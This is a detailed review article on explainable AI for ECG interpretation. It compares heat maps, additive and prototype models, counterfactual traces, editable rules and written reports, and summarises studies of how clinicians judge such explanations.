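Heat maps may be more informative when they look wrong. Bender and colleagues found that integrated gradients often gave the highest scores to electrical noise or a drifting baseline. The network missed one patient's atrial fibrillation, giving it a probability of about 0.008, and the scores clustered on a disturbance in lead V1. A doctor who saw that map would have good reason to repeat the recording. In another patient, though, the scores also clustered on noise and the network was right, with a probability of about 0.90.

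### How seldom researchers check

*A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) examined how researchers evaluate their explanations. According to *ECG-XPLAIM* (Pantelidis, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues, 2025), 43% of the studies in that review didn't assess the quality of their explanations. The most common check, used in 37% of studies, was comparison with earlier literature, which tests whether an explanation is plausible. Another 11% asked clinicians, and 11% used a quantitative or statistical measure.

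*ECG-XPLAIM* presents a network for arrhythmias with built-in Grad-CAM maps, which Pantelidis and colleagues also examine by eye in selected cases, including errors. In one error, the network diagnosed atrial fibrillation in a patient with first-degree AV block, in which heartbeats are slow to pass from the atria to the ventricles. The team suggests that the network mistook this delay for a missing P wave. The guess is reasonable, but it depends on Grad-CAM having marked what the network used, which the Utrecht results make doubtful.

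The same pattern appears in heart imaging. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review of 28 studies of heart scans and X-rays, found that most relied on tools that highlight regions of the image after the model has made its prediction, and that none used a simpler model that people could follow directly. The review counts the plausibility of the highlighted regions as encouraging evidence.

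Asking clinicians about heat maps cannot replace a faithfulness test either, and their responses have been unenthusiastic. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians found Grad-CAM maps unhelpful, and ratings in a study by Riek and colleagues were only lukewarm. Arends and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a heat map justify the choice of method and test it on the task in question. Until then, they would use heat maps to explore a network, not as definitive explanations.

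## Models that give reasons in ECG terms

A heat map over lead V6 leaves the doctor to guess what the network found there. Some researchers avoid this by building models with an intermediate step that a clinician can name, such as a diagnosis, a change in the shape of a wave or an earlier patient's ECG. Others keep an ordinary network and explain its behaviour with a rule, an altered ECG trace or a paragraph of text.

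Any of these could give the woman's doctor the explanation "VT, because the QRS complex in V6 has reversed". To compare them, suppose that the explanation is false because a nurse misplaced the V6 electrode. If someone corrects the recording and the probability of VT doesn't change, the reversal probably wasn't the reason for the result. In a weighted sum of measurements, correcting an error changes the total by the error multiplied by that measurement's weight, but the effect of a correction is less predictable in the newer designs.

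### Sums of named diagnoses

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model*, built one for structural heart disease, the same target as EchoNext. They took a network that other researchers had pretrained on ECGs and trained it further on PTB-XL, a public collection of about 21,800 German ECGs that cardiologists have labelled with 71 standard diagnoses and findings. For each new ECG the network produces 71 probabilities, for conditions such as atrial fibrillation or a thickened left ventricle. The final model computes

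*s* = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*p*ⱼ),

where the seven *z* values are age, sex and ordinary ECG measurements, *p*ⱼ is the network's probability for diagnosis *j*, and *f*ⱼ is a smooth curve that Zhou and colleagues fitted to patients' echocardiogram results. The total *s* converts to a probability of heart disease as in the VT Prediction Model.

A doctor can therefore see how many points each diagnosis added. In the four curves that Zhou and colleagues show, including those for atrial fibrillation and an old heart attack in the lower wall, the points tend to rise with the probability, as a cardiologist would expect. The model had an AUC of 0.828 on 5,442 test patients from Columbia University's hospital, against 0.820 for a network that the EchoNext team had released. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the readable sum did about as well as the network. A logistic regression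 on the seven *z* values alone reached 0.748, and adding the 71 probabilities raised it to 0.808, so most of the gain came from the part of the model that nobody can read.

The doctor can follow how the model adds up the points, but not how the neural network arrived at a probability such as "left ventricular hypertrophy 0.70". Zhou and colleagues report the accuracy of the 71 probabilities only on PTB-XL, where the average AUC was 0.945. Suppose that in one patient the 0.70 adds 0.8 points and brings the total to 0.5, a 62% probability of heart disease. The doctor sees no sign of hypertrophy on the trace and enters 0.10 instead, which the curve converts to −0.2 points. The total falls to −0.5 and the probability to 38%.

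That correction could make the answer worse. Zhou and colleagues fitted the curves to the network's probabilities, including its mistakes. If the network tends to give high hypertrophy scores to hearts that are enlarged in some other way, the 0.70 was useful information with the wrong label, and the doctor has removed it. The 71 labels also overlap. PTB-XL has one code for hypertrophy and another for the tall waves that suggest it, so the points for a single condition may be split between them.

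An older design has the opposite weakness. Tison, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Automated and Interpretable Patient ECG Profiles for Disease Detection, Tracking, and Discovery*, used software to divide the ECG into its waves and describe it with 725 numbers: the heart rate, four durations and 720 voltages taken at fixed points along the waves in twelve leads. All of these are on the trace, but they went into boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. As with May and colleagues' random forest, the importance scores describe only the model as a whole, not its reasons for an individual result. The AUC ranged from 0.94 for high pressure in the lung arteries to 0.77 for a floppy mitral valve. Readable inputs also depend on good measurement, and the team kept only ECGs on which its intervals closely matched those of the hospital's software.

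### A new formula for every ECG

*ECG-IMN* (Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but uses a neural network to produce new weights for each ECG. A ten-second, 12-lead recording at 500 readings a second has 60,000 voltages. The network generates a weight for each one and a constant, and the score is the sum of every voltage times its weight, plus the constant. The clinician sees a heat map of these products, with positive patches counting towards the disease and negative ones towards a normal ECG. The patches and the constant add up exactly to the score, whereas some attribution methods only approximate the network.

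The team trained a separate model for each type of disease, to distinguish ECGs with that disease from normal ones in PTB-XL. For heart attacks, the AUC was 0.963, compared with 0.979 for an ordinary network. The gap was usually below 0.02 for the other diseases too. These tasks are easier than hospital work because they leave out every ECG that is neither normal nor an example of the chosen disease.

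The exact arithmetic tells a doctor less than it seems to. Take the toy heartbeat with a P wave of 1, a QRS complex of 3 and a T wave of 2, scored by *s* = 2*q* + *qt* − *p*. A network could write this as a weighted sum in more than one way:

| Weights for P, QRS and T | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 4 and 0 | −1, 12 and 0 | 11 |
| −1, 2 and 3 | −1, 6 and 6 | 11 |

Both are correct for this heartbeat. A doctor who saw the top row would conclude that the T wave made no difference. But flattening the T wave lowers the score to 5, because the network then gives a smaller weight to the QRS complex. The formula holds for only one ECG and doesn't show how the weights would change if the ECG did.

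Thambawita and colleagues offer a web tool that lets users delete a lead or segment and see the new probability. They don't specify whether the network recalculates the weights after the deletion. If the network doesn't, the tool only subtracts the number already on the heat map.

The software shifts each lead to an average of zero, so a stretch of trace near the average, such as where the P wave is missing in atrial fibrillation, contributes almost nothing, however large its weight. This is the bias towards tall waves that Gumpfer and colleagues found in attribution methods. Thambawita and colleagues also suggest adding up the products over windows of about half a second to reduce noise. At the woman's 160 beats a minute, one window would contain a whole beat and a third of the next, so a doctor couldn't see whether the QRS complex or the T wave had contributed.

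### Factors that redraw the heartbeat

A variational autoencoder uses one network to compress an ECG into a short list of numbers and another to redraw the ECG from that list. Van de Leur, Bos and colleagues, in *Improving explainability of deep neural network-based electrocardiogram interpretation using variational auto-encoders*, trained one on 1.1 million averaged heartbeats from Utrecht, without any diagnoses. It used 21 of the 32 numbers available. A user can find out what a number represents by changing it, keeping the others fixed, and looking at the redrawn beat. One of the numbers has a correlation of 0.96 with heart rate.

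The redrawn beats show how a wave changes as well as where. Van de Leur and colleagues found that one of the strongest predictors of a weakly pumping heart was a factor that raises the ST segment. They inferred that the model was partly detecting patients who were having a heart attack, who are common in a large hospital but rare in a screening programme.

To make predictions, the team fed the factors into conventional statistical models. For standard ECG diagnoses they used logistic regression, which reached an average AUC of 0.94, against 0.96 for a neural network and 0.73 for the hospital's rule-based program. To predict a weak heart pump and death within a year, they used boosted trees, which scored 0.90 and 0.76 respectively, against 0.91 and 0.75 for neural networks. The trees are not readable, so the team used SHAP, a post-hoc method, to find out which factors had mattered.

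People also have to name the factors. The factor most closely related to QRS duration has a correlation of only −0.47 with it, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in duration. Labelling it "QRS width" would be wrong for many patients, and the label would not affect the model's output. The redrawing also worked worst for rare patterns. The average correlation between original and redrawn beats was 0.90, but it was between 0.62 and 0.70 for VT and suspected heart attacks with ST elevation. Averaging the beats also removes independent P waves, the most trusted sign of VT, so the woman's doctor would do better with the original trace.

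The factors can depend on particular equipment. *External validation of an explainable electrocardiogram-only deep learning algorithm* tests whether the method can predict who benefits from a pacemaker that coordinates the two ventricles. The researchers had to retrain the model because the original accepted averaged beats from only one manufacturer's system. The retrained model performed as well as the original, but retraining can change what each factor represents, so someone has to check the factors' names again.

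Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, measured how much predictive performance is lost with each step towards readable factors. They trained an autoencoder with 80 useful factors on about 1.2 million ECGs from Boston and 2.2 million from Brazil, and compared six ways of predicting a person's age, sex and risk of dying within five years.

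| Model | Input | Average error in age | AUC for sex | AUC for death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | Ten-second ECG | 7.5 years | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Large network | Averaged beat | 7.6 years | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Large network | Redrawn beat | 8.3 years | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small network | 80 factors | 8.4 years | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Weighted sum | 80 factors | 10.0 years | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Two-way model | 80 factors | 10.8 years | 0.81 | 0.72 |

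Accuracy drops most when a weighted sum replaces the small network. Both receive the same 80 factors, but a simple sum can't use the information that lies in combinations of them. Redrawing the beat also loses faint, fast signals such as pacemaker spikes and muscle tremor. Patlatzoglou and colleagues point out that some of these signals may be misleading shortcuts, so part of the lost accuracy may not be worth having.

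The two-way model in the last row can also generate the typical ECG for a given age or risk. For a higher risk of death, the ECG has a wider QRS complex, flat or inverted T waves and faint P waves, which fits existing knowledge. These ECGs describe groups of people and don't explain an individual patient's result.

Van de Leur and colleagues lost much less accuracy with a weighted sum for standard diagnoses. One likely reason is that cardiologists define those diagnoses, unlike age or sex, by visible shapes on the ECG.

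### A match with an earlier patient

Prototype models compare a new ECG with examples from the training data, much as doctors often reason from cases they remember. In *ProtoECGNet*, Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to store a set of prototypes for each of the 71 labels in PTB-XL. Each prototype is a list of numbers tied during training to all or part of a real ECG from the training data. For a new patient, the software calculates how similar the ECG is to each prototype and combines the similarities in a weighted sum. The clinician sees the patient's trace beside the prototype's ECG, with the matching parts marked.

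Sethi and colleagues grouped the labels by how doctors read them. Sixteen rhythm labels use the whole recording, 52 labels that depend on wave shape use pieces of about 0.94 seconds in all twelve leads, and three labels, such as salt imbalances, use the full ECG. The combined model had an average AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.925 for the best ordinary network. When the team weighted the labels by frequency, the figures were 0.907 and 0.908.

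Explanations of this kind are faithful in one respect, because the model uses the similarity score in its calculation. But the score measures how close two lists of numbers inside the network are, and the display doesn't show which property of the traces made them close. In one published example, the model matched a patient's ECG with an earlier heart attack in the front wall. Sethi and colleagues write that the model "appears to have identified a match" based on raised ST segments in leads such as V2 to V4, but this is a reader's inference, as it would be with a heat map.

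The marked piece may also show only part of what produced the match. For labels that depend on wave shape, the similarity is averaged over the five best-matching positions in the recording, and each position inside a deep network can draw on more of the trace than the 0.94 seconds shown. Training also encourages prototypes for conditions that often occur together to resemble each other. This raised the average AUC from 0.886 to 0.913, but it makes a match more likely to reflect a condition that often accompanies the labeled one.

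Two physicians rated the prototypes from 1 to 5. The cardiologist's ratings averaged 4.29 for how typical the prototypes were of their diagnosis and 4.48 for signal clarity, and the internist's averaged 3.59 and 4.73. These averages exclude ECGs the physicians judged to be mislabeled. The ratings show that the prototypes are mostly good examples, but not that the matches are sensible or help anyone make a diagnosis, because the physicians saw no new patients or predictions.

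A network can imitate a cardiologist's workflow without giving reasons. *BEAT-Net* (Ma, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cuts the ECG into heartbeats and processes their shape, then the lead, then the timing, before combining everything. It matched a standard network on PTB-XL, with an AUC of 0.924 against 0.925, and needed about a third as many parameters. Its explanation is attention, a set of importance weights for beats and leads. Ma and colleagues report that these importance weights fit clinical habits, but they have the same limits as the ones Elul and colleagues' network displays.

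### Rules and altered traces from a finished network

Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, start with an ordinary network trained on PTB-XL. They calculate SHAP scores, keep the points that score above a threshold and turn them into rules, each of which gives a range of voltages for a stretch of the recording. The rules only summarise the scores and the network never uses them, so an ECG could break a rule and still get the same diagnosis, or satisfy it and get a different one.

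Their software then builds a counterfactual, an altered version of the patient's ECG that should lead the network to a different diagnosis. It groups the training ECGs by how similar their rules are and picks a typical one from each group. For a new patient, it takes a typical ECG with the target diagnosis, lines up its R waves with the patient's and copies parts of it into the patient's trace. This takes less than a second. Because the copied parts come from real patients, the result should look more like a heartbeat than one made by adjusting voltages mathematically.

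Such a change should be small, so that the doctor can see what would have to be different for the network to give another diagnosis. But the altered traces differed from the originals over 78% of the signal, so a doctor can't tell which change mattered. The network gave the intended diagnosis for 81.3% of the altered traces overall, but the rate was 98.9% for heart attacks and only 13.2% for a thickened heart muscle.

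A counterfactual at least makes such errors easy to find, since anyone with access to the network can run the altered trace through it. Mozolewski and colleagues also interviewed three experts in cardiology and electrophysiology individually, showing them importance charts, rules and overlaid traces. They report that the experts' first impressions of the displays' readability, clarity and amount of information were positive. Interviews with three experts can help guide the design of a display, but they don't test whether it is faithful to the model.

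*ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) builds its counterfactuals with a network that generates artificial ECGs. In the paper's example, altering the trace raised the probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.77. The P waves shrank and the intervals between beats became irregular, both typical of atrial fibrillation. But the height of the peaks also began to vary, which Jang and Jo note isn't directly attributable to the disease. A developer could undo the changes one at a time to see which ones raised the probability. Without that step, a doctor would probably attribute the increase to the P waves, because their shrinking is a textbook sign of atrial fibrillation.

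### Rules that the user can rewrite

A doctor who disagrees with a model's rule can normally only ignore it. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) built CoExplain, a system that lets the user change the rules. The software first trains a small decision tree to imitate a neural network and shows the tree as rules. If the user writes different rules, the software converts them into an equivalent neural network. It can then use data to improve that network by adjusting the cut-offs or, if the user allows it, rearranging the tree.

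A decision tree that imitates a network can give different results from it in some cases, while a network built from the user's rules starts out matching them exactly. Further training can loosen that match, so the system includes constraints to keep the network close to the user's rules.

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 people, who predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from tables of data, not ECG traces. Participants who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them, and the model's predictions matched theirs more often. They also needed fewer edits and less time with CoExplain than when editing by hand.

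A cardiologist could use such a system to add a condition that the data had missed. For example, changing "If V6 has reversed, diagnose VT" to "if V6 has reversed and the old ECG is not paced, diagnose VT" would prevent one known kind of false alarm. But people also prefer rules that suit their own beliefs. In an earlier study with 14 participants from a university, most chose to write their own rules even though the ones they were offered were more accurate. One explained that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". Participants also struggled to choose cut-offs, and several asked for help with the normal range. Accuracy measured before a rule is edited no longer applies to the edited version.

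### Written reasons

Large language models can give a diagnosis along with a paragraph of findings, which is the format closest to a cardiologist's report. Patlatzoglou and colleagues see promise in systems that learn from ECGs paired with text, because these systems can give doctors an interpretation in ordinary language.

Fluent text is weak evidence of what the trace shows. In the reports that such a model learns from, certain findings regularly appear with certain diagnoses. A model that has diagnosed VT may add that V6 points down because the phrase is common in reports about VT, whether or not V6 points down on this woman's ECG. The sentence would be plausible and often true, but the doctor would have to look at the lead to check it.

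The order of the text also matters. A language model writes one word after another, and each word can depend only on the input and the words before it, so written findings can influence the diagnosis only if they come first. To check whether they do, a developer can change "V6 has reversed" to "V6 is unchanged" in the model's own text and let it continue. If it still concludes VT on every ECG, the written finding has no effect on the diagnosis. To check separately whether the sentence about V6 matches the trace, the developer can flip V6 in the recording, or measure it with software, and count how often the sentence is right.

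De Souza, Fernandes and colleagues use language in a more restricted way in *Clinically Interpretable Zero-Shot ECG Classification via Multimodal Learning and Expert-Aligned Descriptors*. Their model combines ECGs with text and uses descriptors chosen to match expert terms, so that clinicians can verify the reasoning behind a result. A "zero-shot" model can assign a diagnosis without labelled training examples of it, usually by scoring how well the trace fits a written description. If the software adds up these scores to reach the diagnosis, each description does affect the result. But a network still produces the scores, so a high score for "negative QRS in V6" can be wrong in the same way as Zhou and colleagues' "left ventricular hypertrophy 0.70".

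### What happens when someone corrects a false reason

The designs differ in what a doctor or developer can correct, and in whether the correction reaches the prediction.

| Type of explanation | Example of a false reason | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of measurements | QRS duration read as 190 ms instead of 150 ms | The total moves by a known amount |
| Sum of diagnosis probabilities | "Hypertrophy 0.70" for a normal heart | The total moves by a known amount, but not always towards the truth |
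| New formula for each ECG | "The T wave contributed nothing" | Changing the T wave can move the score by any amount, because the weights change too |
| Learned factors | A factor wrongly labelled "QRS width" | Correcting the label changes nothing, while changing the factor's value changes the output |
| Earlier case | "These match because of the ST segment" | Correcting the interpretation changes nothing, while removing the match changes the score |
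| Rule from SHAP scores | A voltage range that the network doesn't use | Often none |
| Altered trace | "This change would reverse the diagnosis" | Running the trace through the network shows whether it does |
| Editable rule | A cut-off that is too low | The output can change if the rule is the model, but not if it only imitates one |
| Written reason | "V6 has reversed" | Depends on whether the diagnosis uses the sentence |

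An unchanged prediction doesn't always prove that the model didn't use the stated reason, because another lead may carry the same information, as leads II and III did in the occlusion example. Developers can allow for this by testing many ECGs. They would correct or remove the named finding, do the same with an unnamed finding of similar size, and compare how far the prediction moves. If the two changes have the same effect on average, the named finding is no better an explanation than one picked at random.

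## What clinicians say about explanations

Doctors on shift can't test an explanation as a developer can, by altering the ECG and running the model again, so researchers have asked clinicians what they think of explanations. Their answers conflict. In one study, physicians lost confidence in a network after seeing its heat maps. In another, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report giving the reasons for a program's output increased their trust.

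### Accuracy before explanation

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed 23 UK clinicians, mostly from emergency medicine, anaesthesia, critical care and cardiology, typically for about 20 minutes each. The clinicians first talked about the readings that ECG machines print. They then looked at ECGs that the team's own program had coloured by the length of the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. Cool colours meant a normal interval and warm colours a long one.

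Most of the clinicians distrusted the ECG machines' printed readings. One newly qualified doctor recalled being terrified when a machine printed "STEMI" on a trace where the doctor couldn't find one. Yet they all expected digital tools to improve ECG reading, and they seemed to think of future AI as different from the software already in the machines.

The team defined explainability as people's ability to understand every step by which a program reaches its output. Most of the clinicians had no strong wish for this, provided the program was accurate. They liked the colouring because it showed what the program had considered. They cared less that the colours came from explicit rules, which counts against the idea that simple rules are enough to make clinicians trust a program.

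One emergency physician, who signs off the department's ECGs when in charge, said of clinical practice, "I actually want to know less". The physician explained that staff already had too much to deal with, and hoped the technology would bring some relief. For the woman whose pulse is 160, a doctor who feels this way would presumably prefer just "VT" from a program with a good record to a paragraph about lead V6.

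A few clinicians did want explainable programs, to learn a program's weaknesses or to reassure patients that their doctors understood the machines. A trainee anaesthetist liked the colouring because it shows which part of the trace the program has spotted, and this "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". That is worrying because the colouring would add the same weight to a wrong conclusion.

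The clinicians were content without explanations if high accuracy was guaranteed, but no maker can guarantee it for every patient. Doctors need explanations mostly when the program might be wrong, so assuming high accuracy removes much of the need for them.

A Dutch study reached a similar ranking by a more formal method. Arends, McCormick and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers, facilitators and strategies for the implementation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram interpretation*, surveyed cardiologists, ambulance staff, nurses, general practitioners and others in three rounds about a proposed AI tool for patients with chest pain. Participants first suggested what would help or hinder its adoption, then voted on which suggestions were relevant, and finally ranked those that at least 70% had accepted. Of the 40 people who started, 25 finished.

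Participants ranked poor model performance first among the four barriers, with an average rank of 1.5. They ranked explainability ninth among the twelve factors that would help, behind faster recognition of subtle abnormalities, training for users and detailed protocols. Still, at least 70% of them had voted explainability relevant. Individual rankings varied widely, so its exact place means little.

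In separate interviews and focus groups with 19 people, some thought explainability would create trust, and others cared more about reliable predictions. One physician said that, as with any diagnostic test, how the algorithm was developed doesn't matter as long as it performs well in different populations. A general practitioner would trust an algorithm that appeared in a clinical guideline, because they had no time to check the evidence for each one. The same doctor dreaded referring a patient on the algorithm's advice and hearing the cardiologist say the ECG looked normal. A named finding on the trace might help in that conversation, even if the referring doctor doesn't need it to believe the result, but this doctor asked for agreed protocols instead.

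Arends and colleagues acknowledge that people who like the idea of AI were probably more willing to take part. One of the researchers co-founded a company that licenses such algorithms. Only one of the 25 people who finished the survey had used AI of this kind in practice, so most had to imagine the product they were judging.

The same is true of the 12 Stockholm physicians in *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, none of whom had used it. One wanted to know which part of the ECG the algorithm had considered. But some participants thought complete transparency might be neither possible nor necessary, and pointed to the blood test for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle. Doctors act on the results without being able to explain the assay in detail.

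Another physician would accept a number without an explanation for some results, such as a blood test for inflammation, but wanted more solid evidence for atrial fibrillation than an AI's suggestion. Doctors can look for atrial fibrillation on the trace themselves, so they expect a program to meet the standard of evidence they already use. They generally can't see a low ejection fraction on an ECG, which makes that result more like the blood test.

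### Heat maps for a blocked artery and for a patient's sex

In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024), three clinicians reviewed 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. They first judged from the ordinary trace how likely a heart attack from a blocked artery (OMI) was. They then looked at a heat map from a network trained to detect OMI and answered questions about it on a scale from −3 to +3.

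Clinicians gave the map an average score of 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness. The helpfulness score is about a fifth of the way from the midpoint to the top of the scale. Their confidence in the network's predictions averaged 1.71, so they believed the network more than they valued its explanation. Much of that confidence may have come from seeing the network agree with the opinion they had just formed. The clinicians and the network were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.855 and 0.872 respectively. The study can't show whether the maps raised or lowered the clinicians' confidence, because they rated it only alongside the maps.

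They also noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL, even when other leads had obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues think this happens partly because some of the network's layers combine all twelve leads. A doctor looking for a blocked artery lead by lead would then see colour that doesn't show where the evidence was. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that a tool with a helpfulness score of 0.66 can still do harm if it can also mislead.

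The reaction was worse in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, where a network had to identify patients as male or female from their ECGs, which doctors can't do. It was right for 74% of the test patients. Two practising physicians, with backgrounds in general practice, internal medicine and diabetes care, examined Grad-CAM maps, including those for the 15 normal ECGs that the network had classified with the most certainty.

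Neither physician could match the coloured areas to any consistent feature. They read one QRS complex at a time and expected the colour to fall on the same part of each, but it usually didn't. Most maps for women were almost entirely dark blue, which marks unimportant areas. The physicians guessed that the network had learned patterns typical of men and labelled everyone else female, a hypothesis that is useful to a developer but wouldn't help with a patient. They asked for the predicted probabilities and the make-up of the training data, and their confidence in the network fell.

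The clinicians' scepticism may have been misplaced, because a poor heatmap can make a good network look unreliable. The researchers blame the explanation method, not the network, and Grad-CAM also did badly when Arends and another team tested its faithfulness in 2026.

Doctors in another field were more positive about Grad-CAM. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, three of five experienced gastroenterologists responded positively to the maps, one had mixed views and one was negative. They found the maps easy to read. An endoscopist can see what the colour covers in a picture of the bowel, so there is less to guess than with colour over a QRS complex.

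### Eleven cardiologists out of twelve

The most enthusiastic response comes from Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*. Their program, meant for wearable heart monitors, classifies single heartbeats from 40 measurements. A language model turns the highest SHAP scores into a short report. In one example, the program labelled a beat abnormal with 92% confidence, and the report listed the main reasons as a QRS complex 162 ms wide and an inverted T wave, both strong signs of an early beat that starts in the ventricles.

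Twelve practising cardiologists read a set of these reports and rated five statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| The explanation of the normal beat is plausible | 11 of 12 |
| The explanation of the abnormal beat is clear | 10 of 12 |
| The SHAP report increases trust | 11 of 12 |
| It provides new clinical insights | 7 of 12 |
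| I would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid | 9 of 12 |

With only 12 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the share who agreed with the statement about trust runs from 61.5% to 99.8%. Even the lower bound is a majority, so the small sample is not the survey's main weakness.

The larger problem is that no group of cardiologists saw the program without its report, which is the comparison that "increases trust" implies. All five survey statements were favourable, and people tend to agree with statements put to them. The beats were representative examples, and the two published ones are textbook cases that the program got right. The survey doesn't describe any reports on wrong predictions, so it is unclear whether a fluent report on a wrong prediction would have increased trust just as much. It probably would have, since a language model can write equally well about right and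 wrong predictions.

Khalid and colleagues say their reports resolve the black-box problem. They also state that the survey measured perceptions and is not clinical validation, and this second statement fits the evidence better.

*ECG-R1* (2026) had a better design in one respect, because its four cardiologists rated written ECG interpretations from two AI models. The new model scored 4.34 for freedom from factual errors, and the other model, GEM, scored 3.89. These ratings can show which model's text is more accurate, but not whether either model reached its diagnosis for the reasons in the text.

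### Similar heartbeats and an editable trace

Clinicians have also tried explanations that they can question. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), 11 physicians and three medical students classified single heartbeats with help from a network. There were four types: normal beats, early beats from above the ventricles, early beats from the ventricles, and fusions of a normal and a ventricular beat. The participants thought aloud as they worked with three displays:

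- The first gave the network's prediction and its probability, and highlighted the segments that LIME had scored as most important.
- The second showed the 50 training beats that the network treated as most similar, with their diagnoses. The most common diagnosis served as the prediction.
- The third added an editor, with which participants could stretch, compress, amplify or dampen any part of the beat and see how the result changed.

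Each display came with 12 beats, and the prediction was wrong for four of them. The table shows how often participants agreed with the predictions.

| Display | Agreed with correct predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted segments | 64% | 73% |
| Similar beats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar beats and editor | 67% | 50% |

With the highlights, participants accepted wrong predictions at least as often as right ones. With similar beats, they were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, although they often withheld judgement and asked for more information instead of rejecting the prediction. The percentages are rough, since they come from 14 people and only four wrong predictions per display. The researchers designed the two newer displays themselves and recruited participants through their own contacts.

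The comments help explain the difference. One participant looked at a highlighted segment and asked whether the network was using its height or its width, the same ambiguity that affects heat maps. When shown similar beats, ten participants discussed the network in clinical terms, such as whether a P wave was present. For one beat, some of the similar beats had a P wave and others did not. A participant saw that the new beat had none and rejected the network's answer of "normal".

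The editor let ten participants test their ideas about the network, but the results could give them false confidence. One physician was unsure about a beat that the network considered ventricular. Believing that ventricular beats were narrow, the physician predicted that stretching this one would make the network call it normal. The network's output did shift towards normal, and the physician became more confident in the diagnosis. But ventricular beats are usually wide, as another participant pointed out, so the test confirmed only that the physician could predict the network's behaviour. The medical students often didn't use the editor because they couldn't think of anything to test.

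*UniCoMTE* (2025) replaces parts of an abnormal ECG with segments from other patients' recordings until the network classifies the trace as normal, then overlays the two versions. Seven clinicians specialising in cardiology rated how well these overlays clarified the network's reasoning. They generally found them useful and saw a possible role in teaching, but they also found clear failures. In two overlays meant to explain a diagnosis of slow heart rate, both the original and the "normal" version ran at about 50 beats a minute. Another removed a bundle branch block but introduced a different conduction fault.

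The clinicians rated the slow traces as unhelpful, which is reasonable for a tool that is supposed to teach or reassure. But if the network classified a heart rate of 50 as normal after the change, the overlay was faithful and showed a flaw in the network. Explanations like this score poorly when they are rated for clarity.

### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. The table covers the five studies in which clinicians judged ECG displays that explained a classifier's individual predictions.

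| Display | Judges | Can doctors do the task from the ECG? | Wrong predictions among the examples | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps for a blocked artery | 3 clinicians | Yes, with difficulty | Yes | Slightly helpful |
| Heat maps for the patient's sex | 2 physicians | No | No | Not useful, and confidence fell |
| Written reports on single beats | 12 cardiologists | Yes | None described | 11 said trust increased |
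| Altered traces | 7 cardiology clinicians | Yes | No | Generally useful, with some failures |
| Highlights, similar beats and editor | 11 physicians and 3 students | Usually | 4 of 12 for each display | Highlights confusing, similar beats clearer |

The most favorable responses came from specialists who reviewed familiar conditions and saw few or no errors. Cardiologists like a report that cites a wide QRS complex because it agrees with what they already know. The least favorable response came from physicians who had no knowledge of their own to compare with the map. Because doctors liked explanations most for conditions they could have diagnosed without them, their approval is a poor guide to how well explanations would work for conditions that only a network can detect.

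Experience probably matters too, but these studies can't separate its effect from that of the task, because each group of clinicians saw something different. The students' trouble with the editor suggests that letting users question an explanation helps only those who know what to ask. Some Dutch participants thought cardiologists might need more detailed output than general practitioners. They also saw little advantage in using the algorithm within a cardiology department, so the people best able to use the detail may need the program least.

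The emergency physician who wants to know less works under time pressure, unlike nearly everyone who rated a display. The participants who thought aloud spent an average of 52 minutes on the session, with nobody waiting for treatment. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study about an early-warning system for heart failure, suggests a compromise. The professionals interviewed liked SHAP best but found no single type of explanation sufficient. They preferred a layered display, with a quick summary first and more detail on request. With such a display, the woman's doctor could read "VT, V6 reversed" during the attack and study the other leads once she was stable.

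Much of the remaining difference comes from how the questions were worded. The UK team asked clinicians whether they needed to understand every step of an algorithm, and most did not. The Stockholm physician asked only which part of the ECG had affected the result. These views are compatible, and many of the UK clinicians held both, since they wanted the colouring but didn't need to follow the calculation. Clinicians can also agree that a report increases trust without having an opinion on either question.

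Clinicians who are interested in explanations may still rate a heat map poorly because it leaves out something else they want, such as a track record or a measure of uncertainty. The physicians who saw the maps for male and female patients wanted probabilities. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave heat maps the lowest average score of the techniques they saw, and one complained that the map showed where the AI was looking but not whether it was confident.

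### Why approval can't show better decisions

Clinicians' ratings help developers find faults in a display. Without them, developers might not have learned that the maps for blocked arteries kept emphasising leads I and aVL. But approval, like the Siena residents' trust ratings, doesn't show whether a clinician will accept more of the model's right answers or more of its wrong ones. None of the five studies in the table describes a comparison with the prediction alone, so they also can't show that the explanation caused the reaction.

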